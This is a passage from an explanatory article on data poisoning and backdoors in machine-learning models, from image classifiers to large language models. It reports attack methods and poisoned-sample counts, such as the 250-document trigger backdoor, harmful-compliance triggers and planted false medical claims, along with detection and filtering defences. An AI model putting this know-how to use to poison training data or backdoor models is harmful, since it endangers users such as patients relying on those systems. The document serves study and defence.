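*Gradient matching* is a way round this problem. At each step of training, the network's parameters move in the direction that most reduces the loss, which is the direction opposite to the gradient. If an attacker could insert the target with a false label, that example would pull the parameters the attacker's way, but a reviewer might well notice it. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, instead made small changes to correctly labelled images so that, together, they pull in nearly the same direction. Their attack minimises

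1 − cos(g_target, g_poison)

where g_target is the gradient for the target with its false label, g_poison is the sum of the gradients for the poisoned images with their correct labels, and cos equals 1 when two gradients point in exactly the same direction. A victim who trains normally on the poisoned images then also reduces the attacker's loss, without ever having the target in the training set.

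*MetaPoison* had already poisoned networks trained from scratch by simulating a few steps of the victim's training, but according to Geiping and colleagues, it needed as much computation as nearly 9,000 passes through the training data. Their own method needed one trained network and about as much computation as a single pass. They report that it reliably succeeds against common networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, when it changes pixel values in 0.1 percent of the images by fewer than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In their main threat model, the attacker knows the network's design but not its starting parameters or the random choices made in training.

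### How a model learns a backdoor

The simplest way to create a backdoor is to add the trigger to some training examples and give them all the label the attacker wants. The trigger then predicts that label perfectly within the training data, so a model that learns to rely on it lowers its loss. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so learning this rule has little effect on how the model handles them. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), attributes much of the problem to the capacity of large networks to memorise poisoned examples without getting noticeably worse on clean ones.

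*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays an outside company to train a network and tests it before accepting it. An attacker who could redesign the network might add a second one to detect a trigger and override the original network's answer. But the customer specifies the design, so the attacker has to fit both functions into the same parameters. Gu and colleagues did this mainly by poisoning the training data.

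Experiments on handwritten digits used either a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the corner as the trigger. In one attack, the trigger made the network classify every digit as the next one up. The network misclassified 0.48 percent of clean digits, slightly less than the 0.50 percent for a network trained on clean data, and gave the attacker's chosen answer on more than 99 percent of digits with the trigger. Some filters in its first layer had become dedicated to detecting the trigger.

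For a more realistic test, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US traffic signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified between 90 and 94 percent of stop signs with the trigger as speed limit signs. They also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

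Networks poisoned with the yellow square, bomb and flower triggers averaged 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 percent accuracy on clean signs, compared with 90.0 percent for an unpoisoned network. Gu and colleagues considered this close enough to pass a customer's test. It probably would be if the customer checked only the average. But the bomb network's accuracy on clean speed limit signs was 76.3 percent, down from 88.3 for the unpoisoned network, and a customer who checked each class separately might have questioned the drop.

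The backdoor also partly survived retraining. The researchers adapted a poisoned network for US signs to Swedish signs by retraining only its final layers on clean data. The adapted network was 74.9 percent accurate on clean signs but 61.6 percent accurate on signs with the trigger, while an unpoisoned network showed almost no such gap. The 25 percent drop the paper highlights comes from a version in which the attacker first multiplied the weights feeding the trigger-detecting units by 20. That version was also about four points less accurate than an unpoisoned network on clean signs.

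In BadNets, the attacker controls the whole training process, and in some of the digit experiments the researchers had to adjust the training settings to make the attack work. Those experiments alone don't show that a labeller could do the same. Zhao and colleagues cite a later method, FLIP, that needs less access because it plants a backdoor by changing only the labels.

### Why a normal accuracy test can miss the damage

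An availability attack raises the model's error on ordinary inputs, which is almost exactly what an accuracy test measures. Suppose the hospital tests its poisoned risk-score classifier on 1,000 messages, 30 of which are urgent and score between 5 and 6. Moving the decision line would lower accuracy by three percentage points, enough for somebody to notice. Label flipping and optimised insertion show up in this way when attackers use them to cause general damage.

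In a targeted attack, the model may fail on a single message that hasn't arrived yet. Even if that message were in the test set, it would change the test result by a tenth of a percentage point. A backdoor can affect any number of messages, but none of them will be in the test set unless the hospital happens to include messages with the trigger.

The distinction depends more on the attacker's aim than on the technique. For example, a labeller who flips the labels only on messages that mention chest tightness may barely change overall accuracy. The test set also has to be clean, because if the same labeller labelled it, a classifier that had learned the false rule would appear accurate.

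### How much do the results depend on the laboratory?

By 2021, researchers had published many attacks with high success rates, but had tested them on different networks, datasets and training methods. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) compared several of them under the same conditions. Two were feature collision and a variant called *convex polytope*, which Zhu and colleagues designed for networks the attacker hasn't seen (*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, 2019). Convex polytope surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space, so that the target is likely to end up in their class even if the features shift. The comparison also included two clean-label backdoors. One distorts each poisoned image slightly before adding a visible patch. The other gives ordinary-looking images the features of patched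 images, so the patch itself never appears in the training data.

The team first recreated the original conditions as closely as they could, using 100 trials for each attack with randomly chosen targets. Feature collision succeeded 92 percent of the time, convex polytope 88 percent, the visible-patch backdoor 86 percent and the hidden-trigger backdoor 69 percent. Then they changed one condition at a time:

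- Randomly flipping and cropping the training images, which is standard practice, cut feature collision to 51 percent and convex polytope to 19 percent.
- Switching the victim to ResNet-18, a more commonly used network, cut the hidden-trigger backdoor to 18 percent.
- When the victim's network had a different design from the one the attacker had used, feature collision, convex polytope and the hidden trigger all fell below 20 percent.
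- Feature collision worked only 7 percent of the time if the target image was simply flipped left to right.

Some of the poisoned images described as "clean" were visibly altered, and one cat had become unrecognisable. The poisoning rate was also a poor way to compare attacks. Even with the rate fixed at 1 percent, success changed with the size of the training set, and this effect differed between attacks.

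Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a standard benchmark that limits how far each poisoned image can differ from the original. It adds gradient matching and *bullseye polytope*, an improved version of convex polytope. The table gives success rates in percent. In the "last layer" tests, the victim retrains only the final layer of an existing network, which the attacker has seen in some tests and not in others. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard sets of small images.

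| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer, network seen | CIFAR-10, last layer, network unseen | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, last layer, network seen | TinyImageNet, last layer, network unseen | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
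| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | not tested | 32 |
| Visible-patch backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

An attacker who knows the victim's network is far more likely to succeed. On TinyImageNet, bullseye polytope succeeded every time when the attacker had the network and about one time in ten when they didn't. Many organisations build on networks that anyone can download, and a hospital that trained a small classifier on top of a public model would give attackers this advantage. Only gradient matching did reasonably well in both tests of training from scratch. Bullseye polytope beat it on TinyImageNet by 44 percent to 32, but with only 25 trials each, that is 11 successes against 8.

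The low figures for backdoors apply only to clean-label attacks. The benchmark left out attacks like BadNets, in which the attacker also falsifies labels, so its results are not evidence that those attacks would fail. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many published methods posed no practical threat but that some recent ones were a cause for concern.

### From pictures to messages

Nearly all of these experiments used image classifiers, but the hospital assistant mostly reads text. Feature collision and gradient matching both depend on changing pixels by amounts too small to see. Words can't be changed that subtly, so an attacker would have to substitute whole words or rewrite sentences, which a reader might notice. Koh and Liang pointed out that influence functions can in principle handle discrete changes like these, but they had not tested such an attack.

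Attacks that rely on false pairings need no invisible changes. The poison in Carlini and colleagues' simulated attack, for instance, was pictures with the wrong captions. Large language models also offer more places to insert poisoned data, because developers train them in several stages, first on a huge general collection of text, then on narrower tasks, and then on people's preferences between answers. Zhao and colleagues point out that an attacker could poison the data at any stage. In 2025, they considered systematic research on these weaknesses still limited.

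A backdoor phrase is probably the easiest of these attacks to apply to the hospital's urgency classifier, because the patient who sends invented emergencies doesn't need to know which network the hospital uses or calculate a gradient. Its success would depend largely on how many of these messages reach the training set and how many ordinary messages contain the same phrase.

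## How much poisoned data does an attack need?

Suppose a patient gets 50 fake emergency messages, all containing the same odd phrase, into the hospital's training data. If the hospital trains its classifier on 5,000 messages, the poisoning rate is 1 percent. If it trains on 500,000, the rate is 0.01 percent, but the number of poisoned messages is still 50. Researchers have usually described attacks by their rate, but recent experiments on language models suggest that the number of poisoned examples is a better predictor of whether a backdoor attack succeeds, though not for every kind of attack.

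### Rates and counts

The percentage of data poisoned and the number of poisoned samples are interchangeable when every study uses the same dataset, and much early work relied on a few image collections of fixed size. Researchers kept reporting percentages after they began using datasets of different sizes. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records the amount of poisoned data as a percentage in its comparison of published attacks.

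Percentages are awkward for large language models because a fixed share of the training text amounts to more poison as the model grows. Developers measure the general text used in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal, is 20 tokens for each of the model's parameters. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) sets the attacker's share at 0.1 percent. Under this rule, that would be 260 million tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters.

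Zhang and colleagues considered this realistic because Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 percent of a Wikipedia snapshot. Those edits would have poisoned up to 0.27 percent of the dataset that Zhang's team drew on. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer dataset. Even an attacker who rewrote every article would therefore control less than 0.1 percent of the documents. This makes little difference to an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents.

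### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a few hundred documents could be enough to poison a model. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

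Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a large vocabulary. The team wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors can only be measured reliably after further training.

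To test a model, they had it continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger and compared the *perplexity* of the results:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(tᵢ))

T is the number of tokens generated, and p(tᵢ) is the probability of token i given the text before it. Text with a perplexity of 50 is about as unpredictable as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

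With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the attack worked on every size of model, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it failed on all of them. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens (more than the recipe suggests, presumably because the models' own vocabulary splits random text into more pieces). So 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, and their share of the largest model's training data was

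420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent

The table compares this count with the older assumption that the attacker controls 0.1 percent of the tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
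| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the results varied somewhat between models. In Anthropic's charts for the study, 250 documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240 and that of the other three by roughly 400 to 500. The smallest model also learned the backdoor last. With 500 documents, the four curves nearly coincide. The team tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so the minimum may be lower than 250.

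The team suggests that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text. The clean text also never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn the rule. The runs with half and twice as much text support this, because the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents each time.

To check that the result wasn't limited to gibberish, Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5 percent. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

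An attacker still has to get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. Anthropic points out that someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make that page longer.

### Counts in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They used between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and found that this hundredfold difference hardly affected the attack. A formula fitted to the results was

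success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the dataset. It implies that an attacker would need about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to succeed 80 percent of the time, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same data.

However, the number of poisoned examples needed varies with the training settings. The researchers needed between 50 and 90 to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German with a success rate above 80 percent, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step, affected the number much more than adding clean data did. The attack took 90 examples at the lowest learning rate and 20 at a rate 16 times higher.

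*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a case in which clean data does weaken an attack. The experimenters fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer someone called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough but 400 weren't. This minimum was for batches of 128 examples, with one parameter update per batch, and it appeared to change with the batch size. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once there was less than one of them per batch on average. With 1,500, the backdoor still worked with 400,000 clean examples, an average of 0.48 poisoned examples per batch. An attack also succeeded in the 13-billion-parameter pretraining run, where 250 poisoned documents must have left nearly every batch without any poison, so a low number per batch can't be enough to stop every attack.

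Attacks on larger models may need less poisoned data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small add-on. The larger model learned the backdoor from fewer poisoned examples, and its accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 96.6 and 98.3 percent. However, the tests on the larger model used only three runs at low counts of poisoned examples and one at high counts.

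Hospitals are more likely to fine-tune a model than to pretrain one. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a case study in breast cancer, points out that clinical researchers often reuse shared models for tasks such as summarising notes. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* covers both fine-tuning attacks and malicious prompts. If a clinical model behaves like Llama or GPT-3.5 Turbo, a contractor might be able to backdoor it with several dozen poisoned examples.

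### False medical claims

A plausible but wrong dose is more dangerous than gibberish because it is harder to notice. Alber, Yang and colleagues studied this kind of poisoning in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article. They implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency. The false material made up 0.001 percent of the training tokens.

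*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that poisoned models gave 4.8 percent more harmful answers to adversarial prompts. It doesn't specify whether the increase is relative or in percentage points, and the two could mean very different amounts of harm. The models performed as well as before on standard language benchmarks, so a hospital that chose its model by benchmark score would not have detected the poisoning.

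Alber and colleagues also built a check on the model's answers, using a biomedical *knowledge graph*. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug and the disease it treats, so software can look for a link that supports a medical claim. The review gives the check's recall, the share of harmful answers it caught, as 91.9 percent. Its F1 score was 85.7 percent. This score combines recall R with precision P, the share of flagged answers that really were harmful:

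F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The two figures imply a precision of about 80 percent. For every 100 harmful answers, the check would catch about 92 and wrongly flag about 23 harmless ones. If harmful answers were rarer in the hospital than in the test, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags. The check doesn't need to find the poison in the training data, and it could also catch a false claim that came from the guideline folder, as long as the graph covers the subject.

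We can't infer from the 0.001 percent figure how many false documents an attack on a larger model would need. At that rate, a training set of 260 billion tokens would contain 2.6 million poisoned tokens, about six times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The number of documents needed to implant a false belief might also stay constant as models grow. But ordinary text may well contain the correct dose of a common drug, while it rarely contains a secret trigger, so more clean data could bring more corrections. An attacker might do better to target a rare disease that few pages discuss.

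For general damage, the rate does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison worsened a model's predictions of clean text. With ε as the poisoning rate, they found roughly

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C · ε^a

In the simplest theory, the exponent a is 2. A small amount of poison moves the parameters a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. Halving ε would then cut the damage to a quarter. The team measured exponents that weren't whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. They propose that rare but influential examples are responsible. They didn't test backdoors, so their results don't contradict the 250-document study.

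### Does the poison get past the filters?

In the experiments above, the researchers put the poison straight into the training data, but developers normally remove much of the web text they collect before training. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison would survive this step if someone posted it in the comment sections of web pages. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in downloaded pages with their own text and ran the pages through the tools used to prepare Dolma 3.

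They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of pages. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

To get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try to post on about 190,000 randomly chosen pages. Most of those pages have no comment section. On the same figures, an attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need to post on about 6,300.

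Those 250 pages would contain much less poisoned text than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, compared with 1,680 tokens for each document of gibberish, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments can create a backdoor.

The type of poison also matters. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. Rewriting would therefore work well against the attack in the 250-document study but much less well against false medical information.

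### Does it survive later training?

After pretraining, developers turn a model into an assistant. They usually start with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. They may then use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the one people preferred. Either step could weaken what the model learned from poisoned data.

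Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using 0.1 percent poison for four separate attacks, and then put them through both stages. The gibberish backdoor and a backdoor that made the model repeat its private instructions both survived. A bias towards certain products and false facts, which needed no trigger, also survived. The fourth attack, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive, though its trigger still often made the model's output incoherent.

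The team tested lower poisoning rates only for the gibberish attack, which survived at 0.001 percent, or 1 million poisoned tokens. They tested false beliefs with 100 million poisoned tokens, so their experiment can't show whether a few hundred documents would leave a lasting false belief.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their main attack survives realistic later training. They did test a simplified form of such training on the German backdoor, using German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 reduced its success rate to below 30 percent. For Pythia, the success rate fell almost to zero. But the researchers knew exactly which behaviour to correct, while a supplier unaware of the backdoor would only include the right examples by luck.

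In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2 percent of the fine-tuning data gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model a backdoor that worked more than 90 percent of the time. Ordinary training can sometimes deactivate a backdoor, as direct preference optimization (DPO) on clean data did in this case.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Graf and colleagues trained models to prefer one company over another, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse. After supervised fine-tuning, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 percent of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 percent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor that makes a model output a fixed command became more successful as model size rose from 600 million to 4 billion parameters. The researchers expect much larger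 models to be at least as vulnerable, but they didn't have the budget to train any. The two studies planted different behaviours and used different training, so size may not explain the disagreement.

The 13-billion-parameter model is the largest in any of these pretraining experiments, and today's leading models are far larger. Poison in the hospital's own fine-tuning data may be a more immediate concern, because less training on clean data is likely to follow it. In Souly and colleagues' tests on Llama, 100 or more poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning were very effective when the learning rate stayed constant. When the learning rate shrank towards zero, as it does in many training schedules, poison at the end had little effect.

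## Can poisoned examples be found before training?

Before the hospital trains its urgency classifier, it can search the messages for poison and remove or correct any that look suspicious. Most methods assume that an example very similar to the clean ones can't teach the model much that is false, so harmful examples should look unusual. This often works against attackers who ignored the filter, but less well against those who planned for it. The hospital also has to decide what counts as usual without being misled by the poison.

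### A filter on the risk score

In the risk-score example, ten "routine" messages averaged 2 and ten "urgent" ones averaged 8, which put the dividing line at 5. Two false "routine" messages that scored 14 moved it to 6. If the hospital discards any "routine" example that scores more than 4 away from the clean average of 2, both false messages are removed and the line returns to 5.

The attacker can still submit false examples that score 6. To raise the routine average from 2 to 4, and so move the line to 6, the attacker needs m of them, where

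(10 · 2 + m · 6) / (10 + m) = 4, so m = 10

With the filter in place, the attack needs ten examples instead of two. The filter also limits the damage, because no accepted "routine" example scores above 6 and the line therefore can't rise above 7, however many false messages arrive.

All this assumes that the hospital knows the clean average. If it calculates the average from everything labelled "routine", the centre of the filter moves with the poison. With k false examples that all have the same score s, the centre is (20 + ks) / (10 + k), and the false examples pass if

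s ≤ 6 + 0.4k

Each extra false message lets all the false messages score 0.4 higher and still pass the filter. Five that score 8 are now enough to move the line to 6, because they pull the centre up to 4 and then lie exactly 4 away from it. The damage is also no longer limited. Eleven false messages at 10.4 pull the centre up to 6.4, and the filter then keeps them while discarding clean messages that score 2.

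### Measuring distance from trusted examples

Real messages have many features, and the average of a class may be a poor guide to what is normal. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, mostly used distances between individual examples instead. The defender checks a small trusted set by hand and divides it by label. Software gives each trusted example an outlier score, such as the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the same class. The defender then sets a cut-off above nearly all of these scores, such as their 99th percentile. The software scores each new example against the trusted examples with the same label and discards it if its score is above the cut-off.

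The team tested several such detectors on linear classifiers, using poison optimised for maximum damage. With 200 emails from the Spambase collection as training data, 40 poisoned emails raised the error rate from 11.2 to 19.5 percent, and the fifth-neighbour filter brought it down to 11.4 percent. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s, poison equal to 20 percent of the training set raised the error rate from 3.7 to 39.1 percent. The same filter reduced it to 7.0 percent, which is still nearly double the clean rate.

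The best detector depended on the dataset. One that compares how crowded the data is around each example did best on the emails and worst on the digits, where its error rate at 20 percent poison ranged from 7.9 to 15.5 percent depending on the cut-off. Paudice and colleagues think it did poorly on the digits because density is hard to estimate when the data has many features.

These tests favoured the defender. The trusted set was as large as the training set (200 emails, or 800 images), so the hospital might reasonably train on the trusted messages alone. The attack also wasn't designed to avoid detection, and most of its poison ended up far from any genuine example. When the team instead flipped the labels of randomly chosen emails, the filter helped much less. At 20 percent poison, it reduced the error rate from 18.0 percent to 14.9 percent. The flipped emails were real, so on average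 they lay closer to the genuine ones.

### Asking the neighbours for a label

In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, three of the same researchers, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), correct suspicious labels instead of deleting the examples. For each training example, their algorithm finds the k nearest other examples. If the share of these with the most common label is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, the example takes that label. The defender can repeat the process until no labels change. The method assumes that similar examples usually belong to the same class and that false labels are a minority in each neighbourhood.

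The tests of relabelling used Spambase, the handwritten 1s and 7s, and a breast cancer dataset, with 100 training examples each time. The attack flipped one label at a time, choosing the flip that did the most damage given the earlier ones. With 20 percent of the labels flipped, the error rate rose to 2.8 times its clean level on the cancer data, 6.0 times on the digits and 4.5 times on the emails. Relabelling brought the error rate back to about the clean level on the cancer data and emails, and to slightly above it on the digits. The defender needed 100 trusted examples to choose k.

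Relabelling slightly increased the error when there was no attack, because it also changed some correct labels. The team used an η of 0.5, and with two classes the most common label always has at least half the votes, so every example took its neighbours' majority label. This could be dangerous in a hospital. A genuine emergency described in calm, ordinary words may have mostly routine messages around it, and relabelling would turn it into a false "routine" example even without an attacker.

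The risk-score example shows two further weaknesses. The false messages at 14 have mostly urgent neighbours, so with k = 5 the algorithm relabels both as "urgent". But they keep their extreme scores, so the urgent average rises from 8 to 9 and the line settles at 5.5 rather than returning to 5. If the attacker submits six messages at 14 instead of two, each one's five nearest neighbours are the other false messages, so all six remain "routine" and the line moves to 7.25. Paudice and colleagues left coordinated attacks like this to future work.

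### Testing what an example does to accuracy

Defenders can instead measure the harm an example does, regardless of what it looks like. Nelson and colleagues proposed this for spam filters under the name *reject on negative impact*, or RONI. The defender trains one model with the example and one without it, compares them on a trusted set, and rejects the example if it lowers accuracy. This works only if the trusted set resembles the messages the model will later receive and a single example does enough harm to measure.

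A single poisoned example often doesn't lower accuracy enough for RONI to detect it. For example, one false message scoring 14 moves the hospital's line from 5 to about 5.55. If no trusted message scores between those values, accuracy stays the same and the false message passes. RONI is also slow, since it needs at least one extra round of training for every example.

In the 2017 IBM paper *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues addressed both problems by testing data in groups. They used provenance to divide the untrusted data by source, such as a sensor, a user account or a version of a device's software. For each source, they trained one model on all the untrusted data and another on all of it except that source's data. If leaving the source out improved accuracy on the trusted set, they removed all of its data before testing the next source.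 Testing twelve sensors takes about twelve comparisons, however many readings each sensor supplies.

The method relies on provenance records that the attacker can't forge, and on the attacker controlling only some of the sources. It is well suited to the case of the contracted labeller. If the hospital records who labelled each message, it can test all of that labeller's messages together, where many small errors may add up to a measurable drop in accuracy.

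In a simulation with ten honest devices and two dishonest ones, the attack lowered the undefended model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The provenance method began to help with about 120 trusted examples, and with 280 its detection was nearly perfect. A calibrated version of RONI did poorly on this attack even with larger trusted sets. The comparison was less one-sided when Baracaldo and colleagues varied how much data each device supplied. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of those tests. In a task with two classes, random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

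| Examples per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Calibrated RONI | Provenance method | Perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4 | 73.5 | 80.2 | 87.3 |
| 10 | 20% | 50.1 | 50.6 | 75.4 | 90.5 |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 93.1 |
| 50 | 30% | 50.2 | 50.6 | 73.0 | 92.6 |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
| 70 | 30% | 51.0 | 52.2 | 72.8 | 93.0 |

With 50 examples per device and one device in ten compromised, the provenance method did worse than no defence, probably because wrongly flagging an honest device discards all its data. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, a later paper by the IBM group (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues), added a calibration step to reduce such mistakes. The defender removes randomly chosen batches of clean data, records how much accuracy changes, and flags a source only if its effect exceeds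 the average change by more than one standard deviation. If those changes followed a bell curve, about one honest source in six would still cross that threshold. A stricter threshold would flag fewer honest sources but miss more dishonest ones.

### Working without any trusted data

The IBM method also has a version for defenders with no trusted set. They set aside part of each source's data for evaluation, and when they test a source, they remove its data from both the training and evaluation sets so that it can't affect its own test. In one small simulation, removing a poisoned source from the training data alone made accuracy appear to fall from 82 to 78 percent, because the false examples left in the evaluation set counted as errors. When the researchers removed the source's data from both sets, accuracy rose to 93 percent, which exposed the source.

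However, two poisoned sources can protect each other from detection. In a simulation in the later paper, device A supplied false examples that moved the decision line, and device B supplied false examples that lay between the true line and the new one. When the defender removed A's data, the line moved back and the model's predictions no longer matched B's false labels. Measured accuracy fell from 89 to 78 percent, so A's data looked legitimate. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest rechecking the cleared devices whenever another one turns out to be poisoned. With k devices, the number of comparisons then grows with k² rather than k.

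In tests on handwritten digits, the version without trusted data improved accuracy when less than 25 percent of the data was poisoned. At 25 percent, it did no better than leaving the poisoned data in.

RONI and the IBM method are also poorly suited to finding attacks that aren't meant to cause general damage. Both sets of IBM experiments measured average accuracy, which a backdoor barely changes. If a patient plants an odd phrase in messages that staff correctly mark as urgent, removing those messages would probably not improve accuracy on a trusted set that never contains the phrase. Activation clustering, which looks for groups in a trained network's internal signals, is one attempt to find poisoned examples that accuracy tests miss.

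### How much damage can get past a filter?

Testing a filter against known attacks leaves open what a cleverer attacker could do. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to calculate the worst case directly. They studied support vector machines protected by two simple filters. The *sphere* filter keeps an example x with label y if it is close enough to the centre of its class, μ_y:

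‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r

The *slab* filter looks only at position along the line that joins the two class centres:

|(x − μ_y) · (μ_y − μ_other)| ≤ s

This second filter is useful because distance in an irrelevant direction does little to the boundary between the classes. The attacker may add εn examples to n clean ones. The worst average loss is then, approximately, no more than

min over θ: [ (1/n) · Σ loss on clean examples + ε · (largest loss on any example the filters accept) ]

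For a given model θ, the attacker does the most damage by submitting copies of the acceptable example that the model handles worst. The defender chooses the θ that makes the total smallest. The algorithm alternates between finding the worst acceptable example and adjusting the model to it. It produces an upper bound on the damage, and the examples it finds along the way form an attack that often comes close to that bound. The limit of 7 on the hospital's decision line is a much simpler result of the same kind.

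The team first gave the filters the true class centres. On the handwritten 1s and 7s, and on the dog-and-fish images that Koh and Liang used, they added poison equal to 30 percent of the clean data. No attack they tried raised the error rate above 4 percent, and the calculated upper bounds were 7 and 10 percent. Film reviews from IMDB were far easier to attack. Poison equal to 3 percent of the clean data raised the error rate from 12 to 23 percent. The reviews contained almost 90,000 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether the review was favourable, which gave the attacker many ways to make poison that passed the filters.

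Steinhardt and colleagues then computed the class centres from the poisoned data, as a real defender without a trusted set would have to. With the same 30 percent of poison, the error rate reached 40 percent on the digits and 22 percent on the dogs and fish. The poison shifted the class centres, which rotated the slab and let the attacker place examples well outside the region the original filters would have accepted. With up to 5 percent poison, the image datasets remained safe.

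The paper's "certified" bounds assume that the model performs about as well on new data as on its training data, and that filtering doesn't remove important clean examples. They don't cover deep networks, because the proof requires training to be a convex problem, which it isn't for these networks. Calculating the bounds also requires the clean dataset, so a developer can use them to compare filters but not to certify a model trained on data of unknown quality. Proofs based on voting among many models avoid some of these conditions.

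### Poison designed to pass

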